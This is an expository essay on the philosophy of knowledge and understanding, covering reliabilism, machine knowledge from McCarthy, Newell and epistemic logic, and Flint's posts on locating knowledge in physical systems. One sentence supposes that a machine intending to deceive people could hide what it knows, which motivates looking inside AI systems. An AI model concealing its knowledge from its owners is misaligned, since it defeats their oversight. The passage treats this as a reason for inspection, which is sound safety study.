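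Chicken sexers can describe some of what they look for, although Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that experts say they often have no idea how they decide. One recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". The professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said they were looking for the bead, and some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Carlson could circle the place on a photograph. When the researchers sketched the difference they had noticed, a convex bead in males and a flat or concave one in females, he agreed that it was the telling sign. Much earlier, according to Oregon State University, a Japanese pioneer named Kojima examined 20,000 chicks and then wrote a guide to the forms and colors of the bump.

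Biederman and Shiffrar also tested whether knowing the sign was enough to sex chicks. They asked 36 students and faculty members to judge the sex of the chicks in 18 photographs, half of them of males. The average score was 60.5 percent. Half the group then spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and scored 84 percent on the same pictures in a new order. The others tried again without instruction and did slightly worse than before. The professionals scored only 72 percent, because the pictures showed rare and difficult types and they could not squeeze the chicks to see the bead better. After instruction, the amateurs also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

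The professionals never misjudged the most common types in photographs, which have no smell, so the story that sexers rely on smell is very doubtful. The experiment does not prove that sexers consciously apply the rule about shape. None of them remembered seeing simple diagrams in training, which consisted of sexing live birds while experts checked the results. They also spent years learning rare types for which the rule is little help, and these may be the cases they cannot explain. Still, a working sexer can usually state some of her grounds for a judgment, and her long record of being right is a further ground. Her case therefore gives externalism only modest support. The philosophers' example needs a beginner who is just as accurate but knows neither the sign nor her own record, and it is much less obvious that this person knows a chick's sex.

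### Norman, Truetemp and the examinee

Laurence BonJour described a similar person in 1980. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence about whether such a power is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or other experience. BonJour judges that Norman's belief is not justified, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch. Goldman's first principle implies that it is justified. Ramsey had come close to the problem in his note, where he asked whether telepathy is knowledge. He saw that the question could be about whether the process reliably creates true beliefs, or about whether the feeling of receiving a thought guarantees its truth to someone with no opinion about telepathy.

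Keith Lehrer's 1990 example replaces the psychic power with a machine. A surgeon implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head without his knowledge. It contains a very accurate thermometer and a small computer that generates thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks them. He now thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows this. The case challenges Armstrong's comparison of knowledge to a good thermometer, since Truetemp's belief indicates the temperature as well as such a thermometer does.

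In one of several reliabilist replies, Goldman suggested in 1992 that people judge such cases using mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance resembles the bad ones, so people reject Norman's belief even after hearing that his power works. This may well explain their reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction is correct. If clairvoyance's only fault is its reputation, people who had grown up among successful clairvoyants would be right to accept Norman's belief.

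Jack Lyons concedes that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. He holds that a belief not inferred from others is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", such as vision, which develops through learning and inborn constraints and does not work by steps its owner can introspect. Readers tend to imagine that Norman acquired his clairvoyance suddenly, perhaps from radioactive waste, and Truetemp's device was implanted. The proposal therefore gives the expected answer that neither man's belief is justified, but it would favor a clairvoyant who had developed the power from infancy. BonJour could object that such a clairvoyant has no more reason to trust his power than Norman does.

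Goldman had earlier suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified but that something then defeats it. Someone who sees a red vase should stop trusting her eyes if a friend tells her it is a white vase under red light, even if the friend is wrong. Similarly, Norman should ask himself how he could know where the President is, and he would find no answer. This is probably the most natural account of what seems wrong with Norman, but it means that a person's view of her own reliability matters after all, at least if she can form one.

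Ernest Sosa distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. In his 1985 account, a person has animal knowledge when her belief is a direct response to the facts, for instance through perception or memory, with little or no reflection or understanding. Reflective knowledge also requires her to understand how the belief fits into a wider picture that includes how she came by it. He later compared believing to archery. A shot may be skilful and hit the target, but it is apt only if it hits because of the skill. Animal knowledge is apt belief, and reflective knowledge is apt belief that the believer also aptly takes to be apt.

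On Sosa's view, Norman and Truetemp may have animal knowledge, and BonJour and Lehrer were asking for reflective knowledge. One could still deny that Truetemp shows any skill of his own when a hidden implant produces his correct beliefs. Lehrer says that Truetemp has correct information but does not know that it is correct, and he thinks this falls short of knowledge of any kind. Lehrer and Sosa largely agree about Truetemp's condition, so their dispute is partly about what the word "knowledge" should cover.

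Reflective knowledge must not be too easy to acquire. Jonathan Vogel imagines Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows without any reason to think it reliable. She notes that it reads "full" and, trusting it, that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings she infers that the gauge is reliable, though her procedure could never have detected an error. Truetemp could use the same empty procedure to reassure himself. The chicken-sexers had a real check, since they settled disputes by cutting the bird open and looking at its sex organs. A sexer whose judgments have repeatedly passed that check has good reason to think them reliable, but she may have no idea why the shape of the bead goes with the sex of the bird.

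In 1966 Colin Radford described someone who seems to know something without believing it. Jean, a French Canadian, insists that he has never learned any English history. A friend quizzes him anyway, and Jean thinks he is guessing. He gets some questions wrong but others right, including the year Queen Elizabeth I died, 1603. Later he remembers that he once had to learn such dates at school. Radford concludes that Jean knew the date all along, although he had no confidence in it and so did not believe it. If Radford is right, Ramsey was wrong to require certainty, and every definition of knowledge that requires belief faces a counterexample.

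Armstrong replied that Jean did believe it, without being aware of it. If his school had taught him a wrong date and he had given that date as his "guess", we would say he was acting on a false belief, so we should credit him with a true one in the actual case. Stalnaker's dispositional account of belief gives this some support, though a disposition to offer a date in a quiz is weak evidence of belief if Jean would not bet a dollar on it. One can also deny that he knew the date. Whether he did depends largely on how many of his other answers were wrong, and on which of them one counts.

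### Reliable under which description?

Any act of forming a belief can be described as an instance of many different processes, each of which may have a different success rate. Goldman noticed this generality problem in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman later pressed it with the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple near his house.

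Suppose Smith calls every tree with lobed leaves a maple. One description of what he did is that he identified an everyday object by sight in good light, which he does correctly 98 times in 100. Another is that he identified a maple by its lobed leaves. In his neighborhood, plane trees outnumber maples three to one and no other tree has such leaves, so he is right only 25 times in 100 when he does that. His belief is justified on the first description and unjustified on the second, though both describe the same event in his brain. A still narrower description covers only his belief about this tree at this moment, and since that belief is true, the success rate on this description is 100 percent.

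The same thing happens with measured rates. Professional chick sexers are right about 99 percent of the time when they look at actual chicks, but 72 percent of the time when they look at Biederman and Shiffrar's photographs of chicks. All five professionals got one of the photographs wrong.

Lyons would describe Smith's process by the procedure his mind followed and any psychological variables that affected it, such as the lighting. This excludes irrelevant details like the color of his socks and picks out the rule about leaves, which seems right. But the rule would work perfectly in a town without plane trees, so the description has to include the surroundings too. Erik Olsson appeals instead to how ordinary people sort things. In experiments by Eleanor Rosch, nearly everyone named a pictured animal at the same middle level, such as "dog", and Martin Jönsson found similar agreement when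 people said how characters in film clips had reached their conclusions. But most people would probably say that Smith saw the tree, and that description hides his mistake. People also have few everyday words for what goes on inside a machine.

Goldman has more recently argued that the problem arises everywhere but does little harm. Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80 percent of her basketball shots and can conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. He can do this as long as the plausible descriptions of her technique agree on whether it is reliable, but in Smith's case the plausible descriptions conflict, so one has to choose between them.

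The surroundings in which we judge a process's reliability can matter even more. If an evil demon fed everyone false perceptions, perception would be unreliable, yet people there would have the same experiences as we do and would seem just as justified in trusting them. Jarrett Leplin and Peter Graham answer that a process need only be reliable in normal conditions, but they then have to say what counts as normal.

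### Whether the knower must believe anything

All four definitions apply to beliefs. A thermometer has no beliefs, so Armstrong's comparison does not imply that it knows anything. Similarly, a fuel gauge can carry information in Dretske's sense without knowing anything. Whether a more complicated device could know something depends on what a belief is. Ramsey's remark about the chicken sets a low standard for belief. When a thermostat turns on the heating, its action is useful if and only if the room is cold, though unlike the chicken, it did not learn this behavior from unpleasant experience.

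Dretske held that a belief must do more than carry information. The position of a fuel gauge's needle carries information about the fuel, but it carries just as much about the float in the tank and the current in the wire, and nothing in the gauge singles out the fuel. A belief is about one of these things in particular. It can also be false, while Dretske defined information as always true.

Neither standard mentions consciousness. Reliabilists have also begun to ask when a group's beliefs are justified. People can say that a jury believes the defendant guilty, or that a committee believes something about the causes of global warming, without supposing that the group has a mind beyond those of its members. If belief depends on function in this way, a language model could have animal knowledge while lacking the reflective kind. Computer scientists have often defined knowledge without mentioning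 belief.

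## Knowledge defined by what it lets a system do

Computer scientists talk about what a machine knows partly because doing so helps them repair it. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes a fault in his own heating system. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. The controller did not know that it had failed, so it could neither report the problem nor work around it.

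John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes something when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered such a statement useful when it helps people understand the machine, predict what it will do, or fix it.

McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK, but no beliefs about the weather, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs. He sees no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. He admits that engineers can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he chose the example partly to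 provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. Complexity is not his main concern, since a car is more complicated than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car believes.

McCarthy offers criteria for judging a whole scheme of beliefs that someone ascribes to a machine, rather than defining belief by listing the behavior that goes with it. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and include some of their own obvious consequences. They should change in response to what the machine observes, and its behavior should look like a sensible way to achieve its goals. If two schemes explain the behavior equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so we should not ascribe beliefs to stones.

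McCarthy compares this to solving a cryptogram. Someone who finds a cipher that produces a plausible message can be confident in it, because two different solutions rarely fit the same text unless it is very short. A thermostat is like a very short text, in that more than one scheme of beliefs fits it. McCarthy mentions a rival scheme, with one belief about the actual temperature and another about what it should be, and he is not sure which scheme is better. One could also say that the thermostat's beliefs are about the bending of a metal strip inside it, much as the needle of Dretske's fuel gauge indicates the current in the wire as well as the fuel in the tank. Fewer schemes would fit a more complicated machine, so ascribing beliefs to it would be less arbitrary.

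### Ascribed knowledge and stored knowledge

An engineer with a complete listing of a machine's program could in principle predict what it will do without mentioning beliefs, but McCarthy argues that the simulation might be far too slow and that the engineer often can't observe the machine's current state. He imagines robots that live inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The robots could know the rules and the starting state of their world exactly, but they could only simulate its history more slowly than it happens. McCarthy concludes that to compete or cooperate, each robot would have to assume that the others do what they believe will achieve their goals.

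The AI researcher Allen Newell turned this assumption into a definition of knowledge. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) proposed that one can describe a machine at a level above its program, just as one can describe a program without mentioning the circuits that run it. At this level, an observer treats the machine as an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge, and assumes a "principle of rationality": if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behavior follows from this principle (passage quoted in *Knowledge Level Modeling of Agents, Organizations and Technologies*).

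Suppose a delivery robot must take a parcel to the third floor and has registered that the elevator is out of order. An observer can predict that it will use the ramp without knowing whether it stores the building as a map, a list of rooms or something else. The prediction fails if the robot has the facts but does not combine them, and it is incomplete if two ramps would work equally well. Newell's approach was influential, but not everyone accepted it. *Foundations of artificial intelligence* (Kirsh, 1991) lists the idea that AI should start from knowledge-level theories as one of five assumptions that divide the field.

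Newell's definition does not require anything in particular inside the agent. That is convenient for prediction, but it makes a successful prediction weak evidence that anything in the robot corresponds to the knowledge. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets fairly well using epicycles that do not exist.

In the early 1980s, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith stated a more demanding requirement, which he called the knowledge representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an intelligent machine contains structures that outside observers can naturally read as statements of what the machine knows. These structures also help cause the behavior that shows this knowledge, whether or not anyone reads them. Smith was spelling out an assumption he found in other people's work on AI.

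The assumption is clearest in the work of the researchers Dennett calls logicists in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to give a machine a library of facts written in a single logical language, and an "inference engine" to draw conclusions from them. If a robot's sensors detect that it is nearing a cliff edge, the engine looks up facts about gravity, impact and damage, deduces that the robot should stop, and stops it. A person can read the entries in the library, and deleting the one about gravity might send the robot over the edge. Dennett points out that the hard part is getting the system to do all this in time.

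A machine can also act in accordance with a truth that it does not store anywhere. For example, a circuit that adds two binary digits switches on its first output if exactly one input is on, and its second output if both are. Its answers follow the law that the order of the numbers does not affect their sum, but no part of the circuit stores that law, and one could not remove the law without changing the rest of the circuit. Philosophers sometimes call this tacit representation. An observer who follows Newell can say that the circuit knows the law if that helps to predict its answers. By Smith's standard it does not, because nothing in the circuit has the role that the entry about gravity has in the robot. The cyclist's know-how might be tacit in the same way, in which case it would be a mistake to look for a stored theory of balance in her brain.

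### What an internal state rules out

The roboticist Stanley Rosenschein used a more exact definition in the 1980s. It requires neither stored sentences nor an observer's opinion about which beliefs would make sense of a machine's behavior. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi built their textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995) around it. Let *v* be an internal state of the machine. A state of the world is compatible with *v* if the world can be in that state while the machine is in *v*. Then:

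The machine in state *v* knows *p* if and only if *p* is true in every world state compatible with *v*.

Suppose a counter at the gate of a parking garage starts at zero, adds one for each car that enters and subtracts one for each that leaves. If it never errs and now reads 367, every possible state of the world compatible with that reading has 367 cars in the garage, so the counter knows that 367 cars are inside. Anything a machine knows in this sense is true, because the actual state of the world is always one of the compatible ones.

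The counter also knows much more than one would expect. The calendar has only 366 dates, so at least two of the 367 cars must have left the factory on the same date. This is true in every compatible state, so the counter knows it. In general, a machine that knows several facts also knows anything that follows from them, because the facts are true in every compatible state and so their consequences are too. The theorems of mathematics are true in every state, so the counter knows them all. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

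The definition also makes self-knowledge very easy to have. What the counter knows depends only on its internal state, which is the same in every compatible world state. The counter therefore knows in all of them that there are 367 cars inside, so by the definition it also knows that it knows this. By contrast, McCarthy's thermostat has no beliefs about its beliefs, and Sosa thought reflective knowledge required some understanding of where a belief came from.

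All this can be harmless, depending on how the definition is used. It is well suited to an engineer who wants to prove that whenever a robot's obstacle alarm is on, there is an obstacle ahead. The engineer does the reasoning, so it does not matter that the robot can't. A machine's inability to reason matters more if the definition is supposed to predict what the machine will do. For example, a program that has stored the product of two huge primes knows both primes by this definition, although it might not find them in a million years.

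The definition follows one that the logician Jaakko Hintikka developed for people in 1962. It implies logical omniscience, meaning that people know everything that follows from what they know, and Hintikka later tried to avoid this. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that two of Hintikka's proposals fail and that another, by Max Cresswell, needs amending. Jago thinks the amended version in effect treats knowledge as a relation to sentences. Someone could then know one sentence without knowing another that follows from it, but defenders of Hintikka's approach have often criticized such theories. Hawke and Özgün, in *Truthmaker Semantics for Epistemic Logic*, explore six other definitions of knowledge on which not every controversial principle like logical omniscience holds.

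Fagin and his co-authors describe a more practical repair, in which each machine has a procedure for answering questions and knows *p* only if the procedure returns "yes" for *p*. The garage counter has no procedure for questions about factories, so it no longer knows anything about them. Making knowledge depend on what the machine can compute is surely right, but the resulting logic is much less tidy.

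The word "every" also requires a choice about which possibilities to include. Hintikka, whom *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* quotes, wrote that to say what someone knows, we have to assume a space of possibilities. He preferred to call these "scenarios" rather than "possible worlds". If the scenarios include one in which a child has jumped up and down on the sensor at the garage gate, the counter no longer knows how many cars are inside.

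### A thermostat in numbers

Few real sensors are perfect. Suppose a room is cold 30 percent of the time, and a thermostat's sensor reads "cold" 98 percent of the time when the room is cold and 2 percent of the time when it is warm. Under the definition, the thermostat never strictly knows that the room is cold, however often it is right, because the room is sometimes warm when the sensor reads "cold". It never knows that the room is warm either, because the room is sometimes cold when the sensor reads "warm".

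On 1,000 occasions, the room is cold 300 times and the sensor reads "cold" on 294 of them. The room is warm 700 times and the sensor reads "cold" on 14 of those. Altogether there are 308 "cold" readings, and 294 are correct:

P(cold | reads "cold") = 0.294 / (0.294 + 0.014) ≈ 0.95.

One could therefore relax the definition and say that a machine knows *p* if *p* has a probability of at least 0.95 given the machine's internal state. Oddly, a controller could then know that each of two rooms is cold without knowing that both are. If two such thermostats report to it from rooms whose temperatures are unrelated, and both read "cold", the probability that each room is cold is at least 0.95, but the probability that both are is only about 0.91. Under the relaxed definition, whether a machine knows something also depends heavily on its surroundings. In a house where the room is cold only 1 percent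 of the time, the same sensor would be wrong about two thirds of the times it read "cold".

Information theory avoids the need for a threshold by measuring how much the sensor reduces uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Uncertainty about whether this room is cold is slightly less, since it is more often warm:

H(room) = −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits.

A reading reduces the average uncertainty from 0.88 bits to about 0.13. The reduction, about 0.75 bits, is the mutual information between the sensor and the room. It would be zero if the readings were unrelated to the temperature, and 0.88 bits if they were never wrong.

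Now suppose someone cuts the wire from the thermostat to the heater. The sensor's readings still carry 0.75 bits of information about the room, but they no longer affect the heating. Before the cut, the heater was correctly on or off 98 percent of the time. If it now stays off, that will be correct only when the room is warm, which is 70 percent of the time, and a heater with no sensor would do just as well.

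McCarthy would also like to say that the disconnected thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone fix it. His excuse, as he calls it, is that we are entitled to see a broken temperature control system where a physicist might see only a collection of parts. A person who had never heard of heating could not recognize the broken system by inspecting the parts.

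### Looking for knowledge in the physics

Alex Flint, an independent researcher on AI safety, imagines a sealed system in *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. He asks what it would mean, at the level of physics, to claim that knowledge is building up in one region of that system. The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, gives a practical reason for asking. If a robot vacuum cleaner had learned a great deal about human psychology, its owner would want to know. Asking it might not help, because a machine that intended to deceive people could hide what it knew. Flint therefore wanted a definition of knowledge that would let the owner look inside the machine without assuming in advance which parts, if any, were a computer or an agent.

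He first considers defining knowledge by resemblance. Knowledge would then build up in a region when the region comes to look more like its surroundings, as a sheet of paper does when someone draws a map on it. A map in a computer's memory is a counterexample, because the pattern of charges in the memory cells looks nothing like a coastline.

Mutual information solves that problem, because the map can encode the coast in any way as long as one varies with the other. But mutual information is far too common to define knowledge. Light reflected from the Earth strikes a rock in orbit and disturbs its electrons, so the rock's state eventually carries an enormous amount of information about human affairs, yet Flint denies that the rock knows anything.

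A commenter called duck_master disagreed, arguing that the rock does have this knowledge if we consider it in full microscopic detail, though not as an ordinary lump of stone. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. Duck_master answered that knowledge of a particular fact can be absent when nothing in the object depends on that fact. This is consistent, but it does not help someone worried about a vacuum cleaner, because by this standard the dust bag would also know about human psychology. Flint replied that he was looking for information that is ready for use in action.

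Duck_master then suggested that usable knowledge has a sufficiently simple representation. A computer that stored its observations only in a code that nobody could feasibly reverse would have knowledge it could not act on. Flint was not satisfied with simplicity either. Notches in wood that record the moon's position each night are simple, but a textbook on Newton's mechanics gives its reader far more power, even when it is stored as a complicated computer file.

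Chloe Thompson, another commenter, tried to measure usability by asking how much shorter a program for producing a fact could be if it had the object as input. She soon noticed that this accounts for the program's length but not its running time. For example, a short program can find the prime factors of any number given enough time, so by her measure the product of two huge primes would contain nearly everything there is to know about them.

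Flint's third candidate definition is meant to exclude the rock by counting only information at a level where a system works predictably. The fourth post, *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, calls such a level a digital abstraction layer. The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into two groups, "high" and "low". Someone who knows which group every cell is in can predict what the computer will do next without knowing about individual electrons. Genes have a similar layer of four kinds of molecule. On this definition, knowledge is mutual information between the states of such a layer and the detailed physical state of the whole system. The marks that light leaves on a rock do not count because they belong to no such layer.

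A counterexample to defining knowledge as mutual information is a machine that records everything its camera sees and does nothing with the recordings. It has at least as much information about its surroundings as a machine that uses the same pictures to build a model of them, because computation cannot add to the information in the pictures. It usually has more, since a model leaves things out. The definition therefore implies that a robot vacuum cleaner never gains knowledge, and often loses it, when it replaces hours of video with a model of how its owner behaves.

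A reader raised a mathematical objection that Flint accepted. The detailed state of the whole system includes the layer, so knowing that state leaves no uncertainty about the layer. The mutual information between the two therefore equals the layer's own uncertainty, and a memory full of random digits would score at least as high as one full of observations. Comparing the layer only with the rest of the world would avoid this, but then a computer that examined its own circuits would count as learning nothing.

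The last candidate defines knowledge by its effect on action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint describes a go-kart whose computer watches the track and plans for the bend ahead. If someone could replace a right-hand bend with a left-hand one at the last moment, the go-kart would handle it worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects itself a little and carries on would do equally well in both cases. Flint's test is to "kidnap" a machine in this way and compare how it does with how it would have done if it had been in the new place from the start. The worse it does by comparison, the more it knew about the old place.

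The test gives a sensible result for a go-kart that bumps along the walls while recording everything on a hard drive. The recording does not affect its driving, so switching tracks does not make it drive worse. But the test detects knowledge only of things that change when the machine is moved. It would not reveal what a go-kart had learned about friction unless some of the new tracks were made of ice. McCarthy's thermostat would fail the test, since it works as well in a new room as in its old one once the sensor has adjusted.

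In Flint's own counterexample, the crew of a sailing ship draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depends on the map, yet it seems wrong to say that no knowledge was building up on board. A commenter called Pattern saw little problem, since the ship had acquired information and then lost it. Flint agreed with that description but pointed out that, under his definition, the ship never had any knowledge to lose. He added that he would worry about a vacuum cleaner that had a model of human psychology, even if it never acted on that model.

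Charlie Steiner, commenting on Flint's post about action, suggested that we count the map as knowledge because we expect there to be people who can read maps. On this view, we can't tell whether an object contains knowledge from its atoms alone, without considering who is around to use it. Chris_Leong had made a similar point about the first post, that a collection of particles represents something only within a frame of interpretation. Flint replied by asking whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep truths that any intelligent species could decode. There is clearly a difference, but Flint's description of it refers to a species that could read the artifact.

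### Information, access and guidance

The counterexamples depend heavily on Flint's decision to start from physics alone. If we assume that a system has parts and uses, the sunken map is much less troubling. The crew would have steered by it if the ship had stayed afloat, just as the disconnected thermostat would control the heater if someone repaired the wire. Flint replies that the ship might be heading for a storm in which it is certain to sink, but we can still ask what the crew would have done without the storm.

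McCarthy explains how such a question can have a definite answer. Two ski instructors may disagree about whether a student fell because he did not bend his knees or because he put his weight on the wrong ski, then agree after watching a film of the fall. They can agree because they share a rough theory of skiing that treats knees and weight as separate, so they can imagine changing either without the other. A theory of thermostats similarly separates the sensor, the wire and the heater. Physics is not divided up this way, which may be why Flint could not find what he was looking for there.

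A workable definition must therefore mention the system's parts and the tasks they serve, and it needs three conditions. The first is information, meaning that some internal state varies with the fact. The rock in orbit and the disconnected thermostat both meet this condition. The second is access, meaning that the system can extract the fact by its own means in the time it has. Neither the orbiting rock nor the program with the huge number can do this. The access condition also removes most of the problem of logical omniscience.

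The third condition is guidance. The state has to affect what the system does, or would do if its parts were working normally, in a way that suits the fact. A state that stands for something and has such an effect is a behavior-guiding representation. In a reply to Flint, a commenter called johnswentworth suggested thinking about guidance through the example of a medieval blacksmith who would like to treat iron differently depending on its composition. If he can't tell two kinds apart, he has to treat them the same way. A piece of paper marked differently for each kind removes this constraint, provided he can read it. One can then measure the paper's value to him by how much better his plows turn out. By the same measure, the value of the thermostat's reading is the difference between a heater that is right 70 percent of the time and one that is right 98 percent of the time.

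This makes guidance a matter of degree, and relative to a task. Ryle's man who could only recite the distance from Oxford to Henley could use that fact for only one purpose. Similarly, a car may display the correct speed limit while its cruise control relies on an outdated map, in which case the car knows the limit for the purpose of informing the driver but not for controlling its own speed.

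## What understanding adds to knowledge

Ryle's man who can recite the distance to Henley but cannot use it seems to lack some understanding of what he recites. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what such understanding could consist in. In one example, a man watches someone write down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, tries to work out the rule, and suddenly says that he can go on. Wittgenstein questioned whether the man's understanding was something that happened in his mind at that moment.

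Wittgenstein describes several things that might happen when a man sees how to continue the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. He might try out formulas until he finds *n*² + *n* − 1. He might notice that the gaps between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or he might recognize the series and just continue it, with no more than a feeling that it is easy. In all these cases he can write 41 next and carry on, so understanding the series does not require any particular one of these events.

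None of them guarantees understanding either. The formula could occur to someone who doesn't know how to use it. Mental pictures have the same weakness. A person who calls a triangular prism a cube might picture a cube correctly but apply the picture to objects in an unusual way. A second picture showing how to apply the first wouldn't help, because people could apply that one in different ways too. Extra premises failed to help Ryle's pupil for a similar reason.

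Feeling able to go on doesn't settle whether the man understands, either, since he may feel sure and then get stuck. Wittgenstein thought the man's exclamation was more like a signal than a description of his state of mind, and that we judge whether he was right to give it by what he does next. The man may well have been justified in saying it when the formula occurred to him, but only because of his circumstances, such as having learned algebra and used formulas before.

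Even the numbers he writes next are not conclusive. The first five numbers also fit the rule

*n*² + *n* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5),

because the added product is zero in the first five places. In the sixth place it is 120, so this rule gives 161 instead of 41. Wittgenstein's best-known pupil adds 2 correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and believes he is going on in the same way. Wittgenstein thought nobody could say exactly how many right answers a pupil must give before we may credit him with understanding.

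Other philosophers have extended Wittgenstein's ideas into the view that understanding is use. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, give the example of the word "bottle". On this view, someone understands the word when she can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever is in her head.

### What the mechanic can do

Suppose a car won't start. A mechanic tests it and tells the driver, who knows nothing about cars, that the battery is flat. Both now know that the car won't start because the battery is flat. The driver has good reason to trust the mechanic, so her knowledge is sound. But most people would say that the mechanic understands why the car won't start, and that the driver barely understands, if at all.

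Alison Hills thinks the driver lacks what she calls cognitive control. She lists six things that people who understand why something is so can do, at least to some degree. In this case, the mechanic can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why the car won't start;
2. explain it in his own words;
3. conclude from the flat battery that the car won't start;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, for instance about a car with a loose battery cable;
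5. name the flat battery as the explanation when he learns that the car won't start;
6. find the right explanation in a similar case.

The driver can reason from a dead battery to a car that won't start, and back again, just by remembering what the mechanic told her. She has trouble with similar cases. If the headlights were bright and the engine still didn't turn, the mechanic would suspect the starter motor, but the driver might blame the battery again.

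Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, explains such abilities by what the person has in mind, borrowing the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea of a causal map. Points on the map stand for things that can vary, and arrows show which depend on which. In the car, the battery's charge affects whether the starter motor turns, and the starter motor turns the engine. The running engine then drives the alternator, which recharges the battery. Someone who understands the car can imagine changing one of these things and work out what would happen to the others.

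The mechanic can use such a map to answer questions he has never been asked. He can work out that pushing the car will often help if it has a manual gearbox, because the wheels can turn the engine in place of the starter motor. He can also work out that a new battery won't solve the problem for long if the alternator is broken. The driver could look at a drawing of the map, accept on the mechanic's authority that it is accurate, and still be unable to work out either answer. Grimm therefore denies that accepting a map amounts to understanding.

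De Regt sets a similar standard for scientists. He and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Daniel Wilkenfeld gives a more general account, in which to understand a thing is to have a mental representation of it that one can modify to draw useful conclusions about it or to act on it. What counts as useful varies with the context, so a driver who understands her car well enough for a long trip might not understand it well enough to race it.

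Even if understanding is an ability, a single performance test can be a misleading measure of it. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object will have fallen after a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations. The other calculates it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, the table is right 83 percent of the time and the formula only 76 percent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Going by the score, we would have to say that the table understands falling objects better. But only the formula gives an answer for a time that isn't in the table.

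Another reason some people would prefer the formula is that it represents how distance depends on time. They think understanding is having the right internal representation, and performance is only evidence of it. But a representation might have no effect on behavior. Chen and colleagues point out that we would hesitate to say someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if she keeps misapplying it, even if researchers found the law encoded in her brain. It seems best to combine the two views. The mechanic has a representation of what depends on what, and it guides his behavior in a wide range of cases.

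### Whether this is more than knowledge

The usual example in this debate is Pritchard's house fire. In Emily Sullivan's version, from *Understanding: not know-how* (2018), a fire marshal explains to a homeowner that a box of old 9-volt batteries sparked and set his house alight. The homeowner remembers touching such a battery with his tongue as a child and feeling a jolt. He can see how the fire started and how tape over the terminals would have prevented it. He tells his young daughter only that the house burned down because old batteries caught fire. She now knows that batteries caused the fire, but she has no idea how a battery could start one, and no other battery in the house ever has.

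Hills and others conclude that understanding is more than knowledge of facts. Reductionists disagree, holding that it is just more knowledge. According to Paulina Sliwa, the father understands better because he knows more about why the house burned. Amber Riaz suggests that someone who fully understands why something happened also knows what would have happened in slightly different situations, and why those differences matter.

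Hills replies that a person could learn from a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat, and still be unable to draw the connections without help. The same could be true of any further facts the book supplied. Ryle used his chess player to make the same point, and Sullivan notes that the two sides are largely repeating the dispute over know-how.

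Sullivan tries to avoid that dispute by arguing that even the simplest knowledge involves abilities. Someone who sees that a traffic light is red knows this only if he would also have got the color right had it been different. A lucky guess of "red" isn't knowledge, just as the trampolinist's lucky somersault wasn't know-how. Knowing that the light is red therefore depends on an ability to respond to changes, yet nobody concludes that it is a kind of know-how. Sullivan thinks the abilities involved in understanding are cognitive in the same way, unlike a potter's practical skill. Kareem Khalifa similarly calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test explanations and reject the bad ones.

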